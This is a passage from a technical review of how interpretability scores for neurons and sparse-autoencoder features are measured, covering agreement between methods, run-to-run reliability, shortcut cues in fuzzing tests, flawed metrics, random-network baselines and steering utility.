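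Puri and colleagues also examined published neuron descriptions that already had simulation scores, for the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity. The simulation score alone was therefore a poor way to pick out neurons with a single meaning.

Averaging the four scores would hide other useful results. In one comparison, a method that describes a feature by the words it promotes in the output scored highest of four methods on faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for each of the others) and lowest on clarity (0.38). Its average over the four scores is 0.48, almost the same as for two of the other methods, so the average would not show that it is the best choice for steering the model.

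Neurons and SAE features also rank differently on different parts of the profile. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, descriptions of neurons had higher clarity than those of features (0.67 versus 0.57), but features had higher purity (0.69 versus 0.61). Features also had higher faithfulness (0.16 versus 0.01), but that gap is harder to interpret because the researchers altered the activations of neurons and features in different ways.

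Boggust and colleagues tested their formal descriptions using adapted versions of all four of the profile's scores, alongside EleutherAI's measures.

A profile still depends on the description, so it doesn't remove the dependence on m. Puri and colleagues assume, but don't test, that their four scores are "necessary and sufficient" for judging how well a description fits a unit. They also note that their faithfulness score can't properly detect a unit that suppresses a concept.

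A similar profile across explanation methods could report a unit's exemplar, visualisation and sentence scores together. It would show that A is a good unit to study with exemplars and a bad one to study any other way. But it would not rank A, B and C, since each is best under one method, and a researcher with millions of units and time to inspect a hundred has to rank them somehow. Requiring at least 0.70 under every method, for example, would select only B, but this is the minimum rule again. Another researcher who plans to use only exemplars could ignore that rule and choose A from its exemplar score.

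## Whether methods and repeated runs agree about the same units

An aggregate score is most useful when the methods it combines broadly agree about which units are interpretable. Scores for the same units can differ because researchers used different explanation methods or because different evaluators judged the same explanations. They can also differ between two runs of the same procedure, because the second run uses different passages, images or participants. Only disagreement between explanation methods is direct evidence against a method-independent score, but noise between runs limits how closely scores from different methods or evaluators can agree.

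### Exemplars and feature visualisations

The human experiments in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* come closest to the test that the relational view requires, because they changed the explanation method but kept the units, the task and the kind of test data the same. Online workers did the two-choice task with exemplars and with feature visualisations, and the queries were real images in both cases.

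The researchers drew 84 units at random from each of nine networks and collected 30 responses per unit for each method. They had no feature visualisation method they trusted for the two vision transformers, so they could compare the methods in only the other seven networks. Workers completed 133,310 trials, and the researchers kept 76,000 after excluding people who failed easy check questions, answered too fast or took part twice.

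Exemplars and feature visualisations ranked the units in only partly the same order. Exemplars helped people more in every network, which need not change the ranking, but the study reports a moderate correlation between the two sets of scores in a few networks and no general trend. A figure caption calls the correlation strong for some networks. The researchers warn that other explanation methods might lead to different conclusions.

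This is evidence against independence of order, though chance accounts for some of the disagreement. If people have an 80% chance of answering correctly for a unit, its score from 30 responses will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of many pairs of units. Many of the scores for feature visualisations are also not far above 50%, which leaves less room for units to differ. Each unit has ten different tasks, so one could check the effect of chance by scoring each unit separately on two halves of its tasks and comparing the two sets of scores for each method.

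### Four kinds of score for the same features

For language models, Paulo and Belrose compared several scores on 56 SAE features. Their preprint gives these correlations:

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Intruder detection by a model | Intruder detection by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.71 | | | |
| Intruder detection by a model | 0.59 | 0.74 | | |
| Intruder detection by people | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 | |
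| Example embedding scoring | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Excluding the model's intruder scores, correlations between the different kinds of score range from 0.46 to 0.71, so features that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.50 means that two scores rank only about 67% of pairs of features in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.71 gives about 75%.

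The table doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because the task changes too. Detection and fuzzing both use a written explanation, while intruder detection uses example passages. Fuzzing agrees about equally well with detection and intruder detection, which suggests that the explanation method isn't the main source of disagreement. If it were, fuzzing should agree better with detection.

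Whether a method marks tokens may matter more. Fuzzing and intruder detection, which both use marks, agree closely with each other. The embedding scores, which probably made little use of the marks, agree best with detection, which has none. Campbell and Fiske's table can reveal this kind of pattern, but the evidence here is only suggestive because 56 features leave a wide margin of error. A measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true one from about 0.27 to 0.67.

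### Changing the evaluator

The evidence for agreement is much stronger when the explanations stay the same and only the evaluator changes. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores from the 767-unit dataset, using exemplars as the explanations for both, and found a correlation of 0.80 across units.

That is close to the best result possible with such noisy human scores. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated the limit, or noise ceiling, by treating each unit's human score as its true probability of a correct answer and simulating 30 new responses. They repeated this 1,000 times and put the ceiling at 0.82. The ceiling is approximate because the original human scores already contain chance errors, but there seems to be little left for a better formula to explain.

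They also tested the MIS on units that nobody had scored before. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then had 236 people do the two-choice task. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, which shows that the MIS can predict human scores in advance. This doesn't mean that the MIS worked better than before, because a sample of extremes tends to give a higher correlation than a random one.

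Some automatic evaluators do worse. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with two older measures of image similarity, the correlation with human scores fell to 0.70 for one and about 0.5 for the other. Yet for the average scores of whole networks, all three measures had correlations of at least 0.98 with human scores. Averaging over many units cancels most of the errors for single units, so an evaluator can rank networks almost perfectly and still rank the units inside them badly.

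When the MIS was tested with feature visualisations, its correlation with human scores was 0.95, but this again compares the averages of whole networks. The result shows that the MIS can approximate human scores with a second explanation method, but not that the same units score highly with both methods.

Language models also mostly agree with one another as evaluators. On intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose found that scores from the four larger models they tried had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 with one another, slightly higher than their correlations with human scores. The models may share some habits that people lack, but the human scores were also noisier because they came from far fewer questions.

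### Repeating the whole procedure

To measure how stable scores are, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between units:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the units' stable scores, and σ²_within is the variance of a single unit's scores across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means each unit gets the same score in every repetition. When the ICC is near 0, the differences between units' scores are almost all noise. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that values below 0.50 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are good.

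The ICC depends on how much the units' scores differ as well as on the test's precision. Suppose a unit's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the units' stable scores also have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.50. If the stable scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.20. The test is equally precise in both cases, but it is less able to tell similar units apart.

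Van der Ben and colleagues studied SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active features in each experiment. They used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity score from Puri and colleagues' profile. Gemini Flash was the evaluator throughout. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- For the draw of passages, they chose ten passages at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly and wrote a new explanation from them. They did this five times.
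- For the corpus, they took the passages from the Pile (the collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- For the explainer, they gave the same passages to Gemini Flash and to GPT-4o-mini.
- For the wording, they compared each explanation with three paraphrases of it, using the same test passages.

The table gives the ICC for each change. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

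| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changes how features rank, except with fuzzing scores. The paraphrases came from Gemini Flash, though, and another model's rewordings might have changed the scores more. Detection scores are also fairly stable when the explainer changes. But every score is unreliable when the researchers draw new passages, even though this change should matter least, because all the passages come from the same corpus and are among those that activate the feature most strongly.

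Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise in simulation scores comes from the passages used for testing. The explanations themselves don't seem to be the main source. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced almost identical explanations, but the score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Checking that repeated explanations resemble one another would therefore not reveal the noise.

### Why the draws look so bad

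The ICCs here can be negative, even though a share of variance can't, because they are estimates. An estimate can fall below zero when a feature's own scores vary more from draw to draw than the spread of the feature averages would suggest. Part of the cause here is that all the scores moved together. Across the five draws on Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124. With 239 features, random sampling should typically move such an average by only about 0.02. Something that affected nearly all the features must have changed between draws, and the study doesn't identify it.

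For draws, van der Ben and colleagues used a version of the ICC that counts such a shift as instability, even if the features keep their order. Their averages and standard deviations suggest that without the shifts, the ICC would be about 0.12 for both simulation and purity on Pythia, assuming every feature was in every draw. The order of the features does change between draws, but the ICCs near or below zero overstate the instability.

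Detection's average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629, so it doesn't have this complication. Its ICC of 0.178 mostly reflects changes in how features scored relative to one another. But the test was coarse, with ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature. One wrong answer changes the score by 0.05, and the standard deviation between features in a single draw was only about 0.055, so a typical difference between two features came to one or two answers. A longer test, or a group of features that differ more, could give a much higher ICC for the same kind of score.

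Small samples of features also make the estimates uncertain. The study used between 100 and 267 features per condition, from one layer of each model. For detection on Pythia, the 95% confidence interval for the ICC is 0.126 to 0.232, so the ICC is clearly poor in this set-up. But for fuzzing with a new explainer, the interval is −0.133 to 0.647, which is so wide that it rules out few conclusions.

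Researchers who score thousands of features often look only at the best ones, so van der Ben and colleagues also asked whether the same features ranked highest each time. They measured the overlap between two lists of top features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Dividing this by the overlap expected from random lists gives the lift, which is 1 when the lists overlap as much as expected by chance.

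For simulation, detection and purity, the lift between draws was near or below 1 for the top 10 and the top 20 in both models. Two random lists of 10 from 239 features share 0.4 features on average, so most pairs of top tens would have none in common. With reworded explanations and the same test passages, the lift for simulation and detection on Apertus was about 44, so two top tens shared around nine features.

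### A check before using the scores

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that others can run on their own scores. A researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one part of the procedure, by default the draw of passages. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.50 and the lift for the top features is at least 2. None of the four scores would pass in either model when the draw changes, because the highest ICC is 0.349. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition that doesn't guarantee validity.

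The threshold for lift is very low. With 239 features, two top-ten lists reach a lift of 2 if they share 0.8 features on average. Someone who plans to study the ten best features should want far more agreement.

Their main result is that choices in the procedure account for more of the variance than the type of SAE does. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variance and the type of SAE for 2% in their table (the text gives 59% and less than 7%). This is a serious problem for anyone who compares SAEs across papers, but it is less relevant to whether a score belongs to a unit. Their statistical model includes a term for differences between features, but the five percentages in the table add up to about 100% without it. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the variation is between features, which is what the ICC measures.

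### Correcting for noise

Noise lowers the correlation between two methods even if both would rank the units identically with unlimited testing. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

Here r_xy is the correlation between methods x and y, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities, meaning each method's correlation with a repeat of itself. Suppose exemplar and sentence scores correlate at 0.50. If both methods have a reliability of 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91, and the methods hardly disagree. If both have a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.53. The disagreement is then mostly real, and it belongs to the term c_um in the unit-by-method model rather than to the error.

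This correction helps to interpret the comparison of exemplars with feature visualisations. A noise ceiling of 0.82 for exemplar scores corresponds to a reliability of 0.82² ≈ 0.67. If the reliability for feature visualisations were 0.50, which is only a guess, two methods in perfect agreement would show a correlation of √(0.67 × 0.50) ≈ 0.58. A measured correlation of 0.40 would then be corrected to 0.40 / 0.58 ≈ 0.69. The methods in the 767-unit study could therefore agree fairly well despite their "moderate" correlations. For the networks with no correlation, the corrected value is still zero, although a very unreliable method could make a real relationship hard to detect.

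The reliabilities have to come from the same units and the same test as the correlation they correct. Applying the ICCs for draws on Pythia to Paulo and Belrose's correlation of 0.71 between detection and fuzzing would give 0.71 / √(0.178 × 0.349) ≈ 2.8, but no correlation can exceed 1. Paulo and Belrose tested each feature with 100 prompts, so their scores were probably much more reliable than van der Ben and colleagues'.

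The formula also assumes that the two methods make unrelated errors. But one poor explanation can lower a feature's score on both detection and fuzzing, and two methods tested on the same unusual passages can also share errors. Shared errors make the scores agree more, so the corrected correlation will be too high.

### How many repetitions are enough

Researchers can also reduce the noise by averaging several runs. The Spearman-Brown formula, which is the earlier calculation for averaging k methods applied to k runs, predicts the reliability of the average from the reliability ρ of one run:

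reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For detection on Pythia, ρ is 0.178. An average of two draws would have a reliability of 0.30 and an average of five would reach 0.52. To get to 0.75, the conventional threshold for good reliability, one needs

k = 0.75 × (1 − 0.178) / (0.178 × (1 − 0.75)) ≈ 13.9

or about 14 draws. The confidence interval for the ICC puts the number between 10 and 21. The same calculation gives 6 draws for fuzzing on Pythia and 40 for detection on Apertus. It gives no number for scores with a negative ICC.

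The formula works only if no draw is systematically different from the others and their errors are unrelated. The steady averages make this plausible for detection. It is much less plausible for simulation, whose average fell from 0.522 to 0.081 between one draw and the next.

Each draw takes one call to the explainer and one to the evaluator, so 14 draws for all 16,384 features of the Pythia SAE would need about 460,000 calls. Using more test passages in each draw may take fewer calls than running more draws, since many passages fit into one call and they seem to cause most of the noise.

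Averaging 14 draws would not remove Gemini Flash's consistent errors. All the explanations would also come from each feature's 100 strongest passages, so the average would precisely estimate how well explanations from those passages work.

### When the corpus matters

Changing the corpus, unlike taking a new draw from the same one, can reveal something real about a feature. Suppose a feature responds to the word "import" in computer programs and also to articles about foreign trade. An explainer would label it a feature for import statements on GitHub code, but might label it a feature for trade on Wikipedia, and the two explanations could have quite different scores. Both scores could be right, because each corpus shows only one of the feature's two meanings.

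Repeated runs can help distinguish a real difference between corpora from noise. Suppose a feature scores 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91 on three draws from GitHub, and 0.62, 0.60 and 0.63 on three from Wikipedia. The difference between the corpora is then a stable fact about the feature. If it instead scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75 on GitHub, a score of 0.62 on Wikipedia is very little evidence that the corpora differ.

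Van der Ben and colleagues accept that some features may be specific to one kind of text, but doubt that this explains most of the instability. Their best evidence is the comparison between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. In both models, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the top ten on the other at 0.68 times the chance rate. Since new draws from a single corpus also reshuffled the top features, sampling noise is a likely explanation.

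The ICCs for draws and for corpora can't be compared directly, however. The corpus experiment used each feature's ten strongest passages, while the draws came from the strongest 100. The features also differed more from one another in the corpus experiment, at least on Pythia, where the standard deviation of detection scores was 0.09 to 0.14, against about 0.055 for the draws. A wider spread between features raises the ICC even if the noise stays the same. So although detection on Apertus has an ICC of 0.414 across corpora and only 0.071 across draws, this doesn't show that switching to a different kind of text matters less than redrawing passages from the same one.

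The choice of test data also affects scores for image networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* repeated the two-choice task for two networks with less extreme queries, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with feature visualisations people did little better than guess. Units that scored higher than others with the most extreme queries did not necessarily do so with less extreme ones.

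None of this is evidence against method-independence, which holds D fixed. But the corpus and the number of activating passages required also affect which features get a score at all. Of the Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled, 258 activated at least once on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia, but only 190 did so on all four corpora. On Apertus, requiring ten activating passages instead of one cut the number of features from 264 to 130. A ranking of the remaining features leaves out those that rarely activate, whose scores may be the least stable.

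## Whether a high score reflects the explanation and the trained model

A score that is the same on every run could still measure the wrong thing. An evaluator might infer the answers from the test's design, or do well with an explanation that is far too broad. Units in an untrained network might also score well. Researchers check for these problems by removing the explanation or the network's training, for example, and seeing whether the score falls.

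### Answering without the explanation

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their explanations, stores the results of past fuzzing tests. Chen reanalysed 1,001 of these runs, which cover 500 randomly chosen features from an SAE on GPT-2 small. The language models used as evaluators had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. Chen compared them with a rule that outputs "yes" whenever the centre token of a passage is marked, without using the explanation, and the rule scored 0.979.

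It works because of how the software prepares the passages. For each feature, a run usually has 20 passages that activate it and five that don't. The software cuts the activating passages to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token, the centre. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest, which nearly always includes the ninth. In the passages that don't activate the feature, it marks tokens at random, but it resets the random number generator each time, so the marks land in the same places, which almost never include the centre.

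The number of marks also indicates whether a passage is activating. Non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and inferred which version had run. If Chen used the wrong starting value for the random numbers, the marks in the non-activating passages would be in different places. If those marks were placed at random, the centre rule would score 0.880, because 3.6 marks on average among 17 tokens would include the centre token about a fifth of the time. The rule would then beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not clearly more than half. The counting rule ignores positions, so this doubt doesn't affect it.

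The Delphi software no longer centres its passages by default, but it gives a different clue by always marking the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. Answering "yes" unless the 25th token is marked is therefore correct for about 95.7% of activating passages and all non-activating ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Chen also found that 10 of Delphi's 50 test passages for each feature had already been given to the explainer.

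There is a limit on what any rule of this kind can score:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks fall in the two groups of passages. It is 0 if the marks follow the same pattern in both groups and 1 if the patterns never overlap. For Delphi's 25th token alone, TV is 0.957, which gives the 0.978 above. If researchers copied the marks of a random activating passage onto each non-activating one, TV would be 0 and no rule based only on the marks could be expected to beat 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it.

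A clue is a problem for the old scores only if the evaluators used it. For each of three language models, Chen found 16 test items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the passage activated the feature but its centre had no mark, and each model still answered "yes" to nine or ten. In the other five, the centre had a mark but the passage didn't activate the feature, and the models answered "no" every time. So the models don't seem to have relied on the centre token, though 16 items is very few.

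The counting clue is harder to rule out, because features on which the counting rule did well also tended to get higher scores from the language models, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The models may have used the number of marks, or features that respond sharply to one token may be easier for both the models and the counting rule.

The gap between 0.979 and 0.838 therefore doesn't show that the language models ignored the explanations. But a score of 0.838 on these items is poor evidence that they used them, because a method that can't read text scored 0.979.

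Simulation has a similar weakness, because a prediction can raise its score by identifying which passages activate a neuron, even without identifying which words in them matter. OpenAI's test set for each neuron combines the passages that activate it most strongly with random ones, and lists the strongest five first. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages, and none anywhere else, reached 0.227. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule.

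### Passages without the position clue

To see whether explanations help when the position clue is gone, Chen took 64-token stretches of ordinary web text and let the strongest activation fall anywhere in them. The test covered 49 features, usually with five activating and five random passages for each. The evaluator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The test used simulation instead of fuzzing, so the results are correlations, and we can't compare them with the balanced accuracies above.

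| Prediction based on | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The feature's own explanation | 0.331 |
| A shuffled explanation, taken from another feature | 0.013 |
| The best single position for all features | 0.015 |

Jev clearly used the explanations, because it did almost no better than chance with the wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, also used them, scoring 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one. Chen proposes as a general standard that a score is evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that doesn't use explanations on the same items, and if shuffling the explanations lowers it to that rule's level or below.

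Jev averaged 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's centred passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored higher there. The clue may account for some of the difference, but the centred passages were also shorter, and a larger share of them activated the feature.

Ranking units depends more on the order of their scores than on the level. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732. Scores on the centred passages also had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the centre rule's own scores, so features that fit the rule well tended to score higher. Before running the analysis, Chen had decided to report harm to the ranking only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first. It was lower, so Chen concluded that the clue affected the scores but that the analysis had not shown harm to the ranking.

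That result is weaker than it sounds, because the test can miss a fair amount of harm. Chen also ran the test on artificial scores that mixed the clue with the scores from natural text, and it detected no harm until the clue's weight reached about 0.6.

The correlation of 0.732 is consistent with some of the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found in lists of top features when they drew new passages. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two rankings of 239 features with a rank correlation of 0.732 would share about four of their top ten, so researchers could get the broad order right and still choose mostly different features to study.

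But van der Ben and colleagues' top-ten lists for simulation shared hardly any features, so this can't be the only reason. They wrote new explanations for each draw, while Chen kept the explanations fixed. The evaluators, language models and features also differed, and any of these differences could have made Chen's scores steadier. Chen doesn't report how much the top of the list changed, so we can't tell from the 0.732 whether a shortlist of the ten best features would stay the same.

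Passages with clues could do more harm when researchers train a model on them. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. The model trained with explanations scored 0.526 on new features, and the same kind of model trained without them scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On natural text, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Corrupting the concept labels

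Even a careful evaluator can give a poor explanation a high score if the metric, the formula that turns the evaluator's answers into a number, doesn't penalize certain mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They treat an explanation as a set of labels marking which inputs contain the concept, and a metric as a way of comparing those labels with the unit's activations.

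Their example is a neuron that responds to pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the two dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of activating pictures that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
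| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation "animal" has perfect recall although it is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision although they are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all three.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for the metrics that score explanations. The Missing Labels Test starts from the right concept for a neuron and deletes half of its labels at random, which makes the explanation too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound metric's score should drop in both cases. To pass, the score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons, both real and simulated. The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the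 area under the curve that plots precision against recall).

Balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, failed the Extra Labels Test because it penalizes false positives very little when a unit is rarely active. Suppose a unit responds to 10 passages out of 10,000, and an explanation covers those 10 and 10 others. The explanation is right about all 10 activating passages and 9,980 of the other 9,990, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, compared with 1 for a perfect explanation. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 for the same mistake. This weakness affects SAE features, the units researchers now score most often, because they are active on very few passages.

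Correlation passed when the test inputs were a fair sample of the data. It failed the Extra Labels Test when half of the inputs came from the top of the unit's activation range, which is how researchers usually choose passages for simulation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses the five passages that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05%. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score, even though half of what it describes has no effect on the neuron.

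Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories, such as an animal's wider family, which are more realistic in an explanation than labels added at random. They also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those that stand for a class in a network's final layer. For each metric, they measured how reliably it ranked right explanations above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 on a fair sample and 0.66 on the mixture of top and random inputs.

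These failures can distort comparisons between units. If one unit's explanation is exact and another's is twice as broad as it should be, balanced accuracy may give both the same score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing both tests isn't enough to make a metric reliable. Still, failing either one is a reason not to use the metric alone.

### Units in a network that has learned nothing

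Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested SAE features with the random-parameter check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained separate SAEs on several versions of each of a range of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model. Another had random parameters with the same average and spread as the trained ones. A third kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the rest. A fourth was the model before any training.

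They also needed a version in which no feature should be interpretable. They took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, so two occurrences of "Tuesday" had different embeddings.

For each SAE, they scored 100 features with fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise version stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. An earlier study of one-layer models also found that such scores differed between trained and random networks. The overlap therefore occurs in the larger models, which are the ones most worth explaining.

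The evaluator scored near chance on the noise version. If the version of Delphi that Heap and colleagues used marked passages as the current one does, the noise-version items contained the giveaway marks Chen describes, and the score is further evidence that language models don't usually pick up on the marks.

A random network can have interpretable features because it processes the same word in a similar way each time. If the embedding of "Tuesday" is a fixed vector, random layers will turn it into another vector that an SAE can learn to detect. The resulting feature responds to "Tuesday", so the explanation "the word Tuesday" is true, and an evaluator can use it to predict the feature's activity.

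The mathematics is easy to follow for a single layer without any nonlinear step. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few ingredients out of many, so that x = Dz, where z lists how much of each ingredient is present and the columns of D are their directions. A random matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The ingredients and their amounts are the same and only their directions have changed, so an SAE could find the ingredients after the random layer as well as before it. Experiments with small artificial networks by Heap and colleagues suggest that nonlinear random networks can also preserve this structure, or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

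If this account is right, the features of trained and random networks should differ in kind even when their scores are alike. Heap and colleagues tested this by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract things. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way, so many of their features probably respond to one or a few words.

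A feature for "Tuesday" is easy to understand whether or not training produced it, so its high score is correct if the score measures how well someone can predict the feature's activity. But a high average score doesn't show that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues make this narrower claim, and say that SAEs on trained models may well capture more than SAEs on random models.

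### What a unit does in the model

An explanation can also predict when a unit is active without showing what the model uses it for. A unit may respond reliably to years but have no influence on the model's output about them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested for such influence in 2023, using GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

It tested the explanations of 300 neurons whose simulation scores were at least 0.8. On new sentences that set a stricter test, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.56. Among these neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Still, a neuron scoring 0.95 was no safer a choice than one scoring 0.80.

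The second part of the study changed activations inside the model. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Suppose we run it on this sentence again but give certain neurons the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers counted how often such swaps produced the expected answer on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places.

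They chose the neurons to swap in three ways: by GPT-4's explanations and scores, by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences, and at random. On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones, while those chosen by their activations had far more. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. The explanations had therefore missed neurons that mattered. But no single neuron was enough to change an answer on any task, so part of the problem is that these models spread a concept over hundreds of neurons.

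SAEs are supposed to gather a concept into one feature. If they do, a feature with a clear meaning should also give good control over the model's output. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal state while it generates text. If the feature stands for cake, adding its direction should make a model asked about its favourite food talk about cake.

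Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity (the number of features active at once). They gave each SAE a steering score and an interpretability score based on detection. For the steering score, a language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

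Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If we ignore ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the many features with little effect on the output obscured a stronger link, so they selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. Steering improved a great deal. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average score rose from 0.133 to 0.328. But τ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

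Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the features that steer best. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall result, because they compared steering scores for the selected features with the original interpretability scores, which average over a large sample of each SAE's features, including ones that weren't selected. A fairer test would have scored the interpretability of the selected features alone.

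The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE is better for steering. The link could be stronger or weaker for individual features, though Li and colleagues' comparison of faithfulness and readability suggests it is weak there too.

### Which failures count against the unit

If interpretability is a property of a unit, researchers can fix a flawed test and score the same unit again. The marks in fuzzing tests are one flaw they can fix. Another is a metric that fails to penalize overly broad explanations. They can correct this by replacing balanced accuracy with IoU or F1 and scoring a fairer sample of inputs. Both flaws can put existing rankings in doubt, but neither shows that a better test would fail to produce a stable ranking.

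The randomised networks and the causal tests instead concern what we may infer from a score. A unit's activity can be easy to predict even if training had nothing to do with it, or if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Finding out what a network has learned therefore requires a comparison with a random network, and controlling the network requires testing the unit's effects. In either case, the score can still accurately measure how understandable the unit's inputs are.

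Rules that ignore the explanation raise one difficulty for the idea that a score can belong to the unit alone. Suppose unit A scores 0.95 and unit B scores 0.80, but such a rule gets 0.90 on A's items and 0.55 on B's. The explanation then adds 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. A ranks first by raw score, perhaps under every explanation method, because its test items are easy. B ranks first by how much the explanation adds, but that amount might change with a different kind of explanation.

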